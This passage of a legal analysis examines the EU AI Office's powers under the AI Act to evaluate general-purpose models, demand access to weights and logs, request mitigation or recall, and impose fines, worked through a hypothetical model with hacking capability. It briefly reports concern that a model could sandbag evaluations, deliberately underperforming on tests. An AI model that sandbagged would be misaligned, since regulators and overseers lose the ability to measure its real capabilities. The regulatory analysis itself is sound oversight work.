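On the systemic-risk ground, the Office can evaluate a model without first asking the provider for information, and without an incident or a suspected breach. It can therefore test a model whose provider has met all its obligations, which may well be the case after a dangerous capability is found.

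### Whether a published finding is enough

Christoph writes that the Office can evaluate a model where information is insufficient or where the scientific panel issues a qualified alert. The Act's wording does not support treating the alert as a condition, because "in particular" introduces it as an example. The legislators could have left those two words out if they had wanted to require an alert.

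Article 52(4) expressly lets the Commission designate a model either unprompted or after an alert. A provider could argue that Article 92 would use the same wording if it also let the Office act unprompted. More modestly, the provider could argue that the example indicates how serious the evidence should be. An alert about a risk must concern a concrete and identifiable risk, so perhaps the Office should not start an evaluation because of a rumour. The September finding would probably meet that standard.

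A published capability finding is therefore enough for the Office to evaluate a model, though the wording of Article 92 requires less. In practice, the finding helps by supplying reasons for a request for access, which Article 92(4) requires the Office to state along with the request's purpose. General principles of EU law also require the request to be proportionate. A qualified alert gives the Office no extra power, but it starts the two-week period for deciding what to do and provides a written statement of facts from independent experts, which would help if the provider went to court.

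CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that access to a model should be a last resort. This is consistent with the compliance ground, which applies only after information has proved insufficient, but not with the systemic-risk ground, which Article 92 sets out as an alternative.

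Three kinds of model are harder to place:

- **A model below the compute threshold.** The systemic-risk ground does not apply unless the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. The Commission could designate the model first. It could also ask for information and then use the compliance ground to find out whether the model is capable enough for Article 55 to apply already.
- **A model that competitors have overtaken,** such as the 2025 model that researchers used against water utilities. Its provider could say that the risk is no longer systemic. But the Office may evaluate the model in order to *investigate* systemic risks, and whether a risk is systemic is one of the things an investigation can establish.
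- **A model on sale before August 2025.** PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for these models. Article 111(3) gives their providers more time to comply with their obligations, and it does not expressly suspend the Commission's power to investigate a risk. Giving access is itself an obligation, though, so a provider could claim the extra time for that as well.

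### Steps before the request

The AI Office must obtain the European Artificial Intelligence Board's opinion before it evaluates a model, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Act sets no deadline for the Board to reply. If the Office skipped this consultation, a provider could probably ask the EU courts to annul a request for access to its model.

Under Article 92(7), the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. In the September example, the Office could ask which agent software and token budget the provider used in March, so that it does not repeat the same mistake. BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory because the provider's existing documents might make more intrusive access unnecessary (BSA, 2026).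 The Commission did not adopt the suggestion.

### What the Office can ask for

Article 92(3) mentions access through APIs (the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power took effect.

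Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the means, components and conditions of access and sets a time limit. Access may include:

- APIs and the provider's internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights (its trained parameters);
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model;
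- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. The decision can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time).

A low rate limit can greatly slow hacking tests. If a provider limited the Office to a million tokens a minute, using the 17.75 billion tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed per model would take about 12 days. At 100,000 tokens a minute it would take about four months, even though the provider could truthfully say that it had given full access.

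The regulation does not specify who pays for the tokens. At an illustrative price of €5 per million, 17.75 billion tokens would cost about €89,000. The Commission could afford that for one model, but the total would grow with more models and repeated tests. The Commission could argue that charging commercial prices is a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation, but a provider would no doubt reply that the regulation does not require it to supply computing for free.

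The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the Office's prompts could adjust its filters or train the model to handle them, which would make the next test much less reliable.

### What industry objected to

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The main objections concerned security and fairness.

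| Draft of March 2026 | Objection | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Access may include weights, source code and whatever employees can use | CCIA Europe called this disproportionate; BSA wanted all three removed | All three remain, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Providers may have to "disable and remove" logging | Both associations wanted this deleted | Providers may have to disable logging, but the regulation no longer mentions removing it |
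| No formal way to object to an outside expert | CCIA Europe wanted one | Providers may submit reasoned observations about an expert |
| At least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings | CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks | At least 21 days |

The Commission conceded more on procedure than on access. It also seems to have strengthened its position in places, since the ban on constraints that impede an evaluation and the minimum throughput requirements do not appear in published summaries of the draft.

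BSA's strongest argument against giving regulators access to a model's weights is the risk of theft. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards and train it for new purposes. Regulators tell developers to guard the weights closely, so BSA finds it contradictory for a regulator to demand access to them. It also fears that governments with weaker security will make the same demand, and points out that the Code does not require signatories to give outside evaluators the weights.

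In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, supports the access powers. He cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR described this evaluation as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. According to Uuk, METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

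The Office could probably evaluate a finding like the September one without the weights. It mainly needs a fast connection and a version of the model that does not refuse hacking requests. It would have a stronger case for the weights if it suspected sandbagging or wanted to know how easily an attacker could train the refusals away. Because access must be "appropriate", the Office should have to explain which of these reasons applies. The weights need not leave the provider's servers, since the Office's staff could work on the provider's systems. A recent Hungarian proposal mentioned by Martino Lena would go further by putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

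**Logging.** CCIA Europe argues that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55(1)(d) to protect the model, and perhaps with data protection or financial rules. BSA adds that without logs a provider cannot check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. Both concerns are reasonable, and the words "to the extent necessary" allow the Office to address them, for example by letting the provider record who connected and when, but not what they asked.

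**Hosting.** BSA also points out that many models run on cloud platforms the provider does not control, and that thousands of independent parties may be running a downloadable model. The final text still refers only to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. This is less of a problem for downloadable models, because the Office can download and run them itself.

**Contesting a request.** According to PPC Land, the business association AI & Partners objected that providers cannot contest the terms of access before they must comply. The final text does not add a way to do so. Providers can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties a challenge does not suspend the decision unless the court orders suspension.

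### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 3 of the regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert. Experts must also declare their interests.

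Uuk considers this weak by the standards of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, reviews experts' industry employment over the previous three years. He still recommended no restrictions on past ties until August 2028, because few people can test these models and many of them work for the companies that make them.

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, public procurement, or direct appointment from the scientific panel. CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments, arguing that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. This argument is weak because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint panel members. CCIA Europe's concern about impartiality is stronger, since a panel member who voted for an alert about a model would not be an ideal person to test whether the alert was right.

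The researchers who made the September finding would be obvious candidates. But if they had used free access from the provider as outside evaluators, the Commission would have to consider whether they shared resources with the provider. If it appointed them anyway, the provider could submit observations. The Commission may end an appointment on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

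### Staff and contractors

Published figures for the AI Office's technical staff differ. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people in July. Pisonero Hernández reports about 40 AI safety staff, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people. These reports may be counting different things, but the first two suggest that about 40 people evaluate models. They also have to read Model Reports, question providers and follow up incidents.

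The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that the Office will have about 40 new enforcement posts in 2027 if the budget allows, and the technology specialists among the recruits may carry out evaluations. The first contracts last one year, and applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the experienced testers at Britain's AISI and at American organisations. The Office has struggled to recruit before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of 2025, but in 2026 it had only a little over 140.

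The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), his work includes model testing and evaluation.

Contractors will probably do much of the practical work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help assessing risks from general-purpose models. Five of its six parts cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. A forum post, *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, values the cyber offence part at €2 million.

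The non-profit FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio will build the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis, a consultancy, works on sociotechnical risks (Technopolis Group, 2026). The tender notice, reproduced in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for contractors to supply new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission".

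This is probably enough to test a few models well each year, but not every leading model after each update. The Office will have to choose which to test, and may start with models from companies that have not signed the Code. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that these companies may face more requests for access than signatories.

### Whether an evaluation has begun

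By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier listed evaluating models among the Commission's available tools (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

An evaluation could have started without the public knowing, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish its access decisions or the evaluation's results. Uuk had asked for published summaries of the findings.

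The Office may also get access by agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June 2026. Since August, the Commission has been able to set a deadline for access.

### Testing the September model

Suppose that on 19 October the AI Office first reads about the September finding in the researchers' paper. It consults the Board that week and adopts an access decision on 30 October, giving the provider two weeks to comply. By the time testing begins in mid-November, the Office should also have the provider's updated Model Report, which is due by 23 October if the provider has signed the Code and kept to a diligent timetable.

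The Office would start by using the same agent software to repeat the researchers' attack on the version that customers can buy. It would then raise the token budget until the success rate stopped climbing. It would also test a version without safeguards, since evaluators need both, as Uuk argues. The regulation does not mention versions without safeguards, but it covers them if the provider's employees can use them.

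The Office should also test the smaller model that the provider released in June and treated as similarly safe to the March model. If the smaller model is in the systemic-risk class, the Office can evaluate it on the same ground, without waiting for the provider to decide whether the March model still counts as a safe reference.

The Office and the provider could get different results even if both were careful, partly by chance. Suppose the model completes the full attack in 5% of attempts. A provider that makes 10 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and could honestly report that the model failed. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.6%. An attacker who can make 100 attempts would very probably succeed, so the larger test gives a better picture of the risk.

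A model could score lower on the Office's private tests than on the provider's. If descriptions of a public hacking exercise were in the model's training data, the model may partly remember the solution, and a private exercise removes that advantage. A lower score could also mean the Office was worse at bringing out the model's abilities. The provider knows its model better and has far more engineers, so the Office shouldn't treat its failure to reproduce an attack as evidence that the attack is impossible.

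The provider and the AI Office could also agree on the results but disagree about what they show. The provider may have set the threshold for its risk tier at tasks the model completes half the time, while the Office may think that one success in 20 is serious if each attempt costs little.

The provider might not be able to check the Office's work for some time. Under Article 8 of the regulation, a provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings in a case that could end in a fine. Until then, the Office does not have to explain how it tested the model. It should still share the main results, because the provider needs them to improve its filters and may be able to point out a mistake in the tests.

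## Measures the Commission can require

An evaluation can confirm that a model is dangerous, but the model stays on sale until somebody acts. If the provider does not, the Commission can turn to Article 93 of the AI Act. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
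- (b) mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

### Compliance measures

Article 53 sets out the basic duties on documentation and information for customers, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, so if the provider in the September example never reassessed its model's hacking ability, the Commission could not use point (a) to make it do so.

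The omission of Article 55 may be a drafting mistake. Under recital 164, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, requests for measures should make providers' obligations "enforceable", with no exception for Article 55. But a recital cannot add an article to the list, and the omission makes some sense because point (b) deals with systemic risk separately and requires an evaluation first.

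Under Article 53, the Commission could require the provider to correct its March file, which must contain up-to-date evaluation results, and to give business customers an accurate account of what the model can do. This would make the provider write down what it already knows, but would not make it run better tests.

### Mitigation measures

Point (b) suits a capability finding best because it doesn't require a breach of the Act. A "concern" is less than proof, so the AI Office doesn't have to show that anyone will attack a hospital.

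The Commission can request a filter under point (b) only after the AI Office or its appointed experts have evaluated the model. A researchers' paper, a qualified alert or even the provider's own admission cannot replace that evaluation. If the provider's updated Model Report confirmed in October that the model can attack networks, the Commission would still have to wait for the evaluation before requesting a filter.

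Article 92 sets no minimum length for an evaluation. After consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, the Office could perhaps repeat the researchers' attack within days, using an ordinary paid account. A provider might object that one quick test does not "substantiate" a concern, but that would be hard to argue if the provider's own tests had given the same result.

The concern must also be about a systemic risk. On the narrow reading of that term, the Commission could not use point (b) for the 2025 model that researchers turned against water utilities, because newer models have overtaken it.

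### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Point (c) has no condition of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a withdrawal without an evaluation, a breach or a systemic risk, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate.

A provider would object that the legislators can hardly have meant to make it easier for the Commission to require a withdrawal than a filter. It could also argue that withdrawal requires a breach, because recital 164 presents it as a way of enforcing obligations. This second argument is weak, because the recital describes risk mitigation in the same way, and point (b), which covers mitigation, plainly does not require a breach.

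I'd expect a court to accept that point (c) stands on its own but to look hard at the word "necessary".

Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure is necessary only if no milder one would work. The Commission would have to explain why filters or identity checks would not be enough, which would be hard without test results. In most cases it would therefore evaluate the model anyway. Point (c) matters most when the evidence is already strong and time is short, or when the risk is serious but arguably not systemic.

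The line between points (b) and (c) is also blurred. A request to offer hacking features only to vetted customers both mitigates a risk and restricts availability. The provider would call it mitigation, which requires an evaluation, while the Commission would call it a restriction. The wording allows the Commission's reading, but a court might suspect the Commission of choosing it to avoid the evaluation.

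### How binding a "request" is

A Commission request for measures under Article 93 may be binding, even though a request can ordinarily be refused. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 refers to "a decision requesting access" to a model, so a request can take the form of a decision, and under the EU treaties a decision binds the company it addresses. However, Article 93 provides for the Commission to make a provider's commitments binding "by decision", which might suggest that a request is not binding. The EU courts look at an act's legal effects more than its title, so they would probably let a provider challenge a request for measures even if it came as a letter.

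In practice, a request is binding because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the provider earns €2 billion a year from the model in the EU, the fine would equal less than four months of those sales.

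The Commission could probably fine a provider again if the infringement continued, but competition law gives it a stronger power to impose a daily penalty that accumulates until the company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power to penalise providers covers only fines. A provider would therefore have a good argument that the Commission cannot impose daily penalties under the Act.

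### Binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to implement measures against a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this to competition cases in which a company offers to change its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement.

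Under Article 93, the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding without first evaluating the model, so this is the quickest way to secure a binding safeguard after a dangerous capability is found. But the Commission would be relying largely on the provider's own account of the risk, and it might accept filters that the AI Office's tests would have shown to be too weak.

Commitments could also fill some of the gaps in Article 55. For example, a provider could promise to tell the AI Office within a few days about any new evidence of hacking ability. It is free to offer this even if reporting does not count as a "mitigation measure", and early warning helps to reduce the risk.

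It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a commitment. It can fine a provider for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", but providers offer commitments themselves. The implementing regulation slightly supports a power to fine, because it refers to "measures requested" under the paragraph on commitments, although that may be an error for the paragraph on requests.

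### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation goes further than a request. It lets the Commission *order* interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted this power in the March draft, and it survived into the final text. The Commission needs two things:

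- **Urgency**, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
- **A prima facie finding of an infringement**, meaning that at first sight the provider appears to have broken the Act.

The Commission does not need an evaluation or a systemic risk, and the regulation sets no limit on how long the measures may last.

The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. The AI Act does not mention such measures against model providers, and the implementing regulation relies on two articles under which the Commission writes detailed rules for evaluations and for fine proceedings. A provider could argue that procedural rules cannot create a power to ban a product. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to seek a model's withdrawal and that an interim order only lets it act sooner. No court has ruled on the point.

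If the provider tested its model well in March, reassessed it promptly in September and blocked hacking requests while it investigated, it has broken no rule. The Commission therefore cannot order interim measures, however dangerous the model has turned out to be, and would have to use Article 93 instead.

However, few providers could be sure they would count as compliant. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art tests, and by early 2026 AISI had already concluded that evaluators need large token budgets. The Commission could treat the researchers' success as evidence that the March tests were not state of the art. Unlike a fine, an interim order does not require intent or negligence, so an honest mistake might be enough to justify one.

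The Commission could also rely on the duty to mitigate systemic risks. On a strict reading, a provider breaches that duty whenever a serious risk remains unmitigated, even if it has only just learned of the risk, so every serious capability finding would be an infringement. That reading is hard to reconcile with the duty to assess "possible" risks, which seems to require providers to take proper steps rather than guarantee a result. On this more lenient reading, the infringement begins when the provider knows about the finding and delays without good reason.

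| Power | Must the AI Office evaluate first? | Must the provider have broken the Act? | Must the risk be systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance measures | No | Yes, Article 53 or 54 | No |
| Mitigation measures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Binding commitments | No | No | Yes |
| Interim measures | No | Yes, at first sight | No, but serious damage must threaten |
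| Fines | No | Yes, intentionally or negligently | No |

### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the ceiling for all fines on model providers as 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for a company like Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, and notes that the EU's limits are higher for online platforms (6%) and data protection (4%).

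The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignored a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing Article 55, for example by failing to reassess a risk. It cannot use Article 93's compliance measures to require the reassessment, but the threat of a fine may have much the same effect.

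In the September example, a fine would have to rest on what the provider did before or after discovering the dangerous ability, because the discovery itself is not a ground for one. The weak tests in March are a doubtful basis, because Article 101 began to apply only in August 2026 and EU law forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if the provider had reason to doubt the March results but left them uncorrected after August.

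Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when the conduct ends. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time a court case is pending.

The amount of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether these commitments raise or lower the fine, but they presumably lower it for a provider that kept them.

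### The provider's rights

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore a late response but can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full documents. This protects other companies' secrets, and could protect the researchers' agent setup too. But the provider's engineers, who are best placed to notice a mistake in the AI Office's tests, would see only the redacted version. The provider has no right to see the internal documents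 of the Commission or the scientific panel.

When the Commission requests measures from a company, Article 94 gives the company the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. RGPD's *Article 94* page summarises these as the rights to be informed, to present arguments and to challenge decisions. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before acting, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

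The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The EU courts can annul requests for measures and interim orders if they are unlawful, but cannot replace them with measures of their own.

**Reopening a case.** If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings. Under Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation, it can reopen them if there is "a significant change to the systemic risks" that the model poses. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or incorrect information, and test scores that were far too low would seem to qualify. The list of reasons is not exhaustive. A provider would therefore gain little by arguing that a newly discovered ability does not change the risk because the model had it all along.

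The Commission can impose a fine in a reopened case only if there has been an infringement. If the provider has met its obligations, a new finding about its model would be a reason for the Commission to look again, and perhaps to request mitigation.

### The Commission's warning and the first cases

On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the Commission could take models off the market or recall them "in extreme cases", according to an AFP report that Cornelißen quotes.

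Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. He thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and that a restriction could simply make some versions or features of a model unavailable in the EU. Regnier was describing the Commission's powers, not announcing that it would use them. The words "extreme cases" do not appear in Article 93, which suggests that the Commission itself regards recall as a last resort.

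Almost three months later, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a spokesperson's remarks that Stanciuc reported on 6 December. It had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that a company broke the law.

Bloomberg's sources said that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If so, the alleged breach would be of Article 55, and the Commission could pursue it with a fine but not with a compliance measure under Article 93. The implementing regulation provides for interim measures only "before opening proceedings", so the Commission would have to decide on them by then. Once proceedings were open, on a literal reading, it would have to rely on requests.

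### Two outcomes for the September model

In the September example, the AI Office begins testing the model on 16 November and takes 20 business days, until 11 December.

**The provider cooperates.** It blocked most hacking requests in September and sent the Office an updated Model Report by 23 October. The Office's tests confirm that the March model can attack a network and that the filters stop most attempts. They also show that the smaller model released in June has a weaker form of this ability and no such filters.

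The Office invites the provider to a structured dialogue in December. The provider offers to restrict hacking features on both models to vetted customers, repeat its tests every quarter with a larger token budget, and report new findings within five business days. At the end of January 2027, the Commission makes these commitments binding. It imposes no fine because the provider reacted promptly and any weakness in the March tests predates the Commission's power to fine.

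The provider could have offered the same commitments in October, before the evaluation. The Commission might then have accepted a promise about the March model alone, and nobody would have tested the June model.

**The provider resists.** In September it decides that an attack on a practice network proves nothing, and it changes neither its filters nor its Model Report. In November it refuses to give the Office a version without safeguards and can be fined for denying access. The Office instead buys an ordinary account and repeats the attack on the version that customers use.

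The Commission now has an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern. On 11 January 2027 it tells the provider that it intends to request filters and gives the provider ten working days, until 25 January, to comment. It makes the request on 1 February and sets a deadline of 15 February. The provider ignores the request and keeps selling the model.

If the Commission then opens proceedings, it must draw up preliminary findings and give the provider access to the file and at least 21 days to reply. A fine before autumn 2027 would be quick, and the model could remain on sale until then, a year after the researchers' discovery.

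An interim order would be much faster. The Commission could ask the provider in October what it had done about the finding and give it a week to answer. If the provider admitted that it had done nothing since 7 September, the Commission would have a strong prima facie case that the provider had breached Article 55, and could order the model off the EU market in early November. The provider could ask the EU courts to suspend the order, and would probably argue that the Commission had no power to make it.
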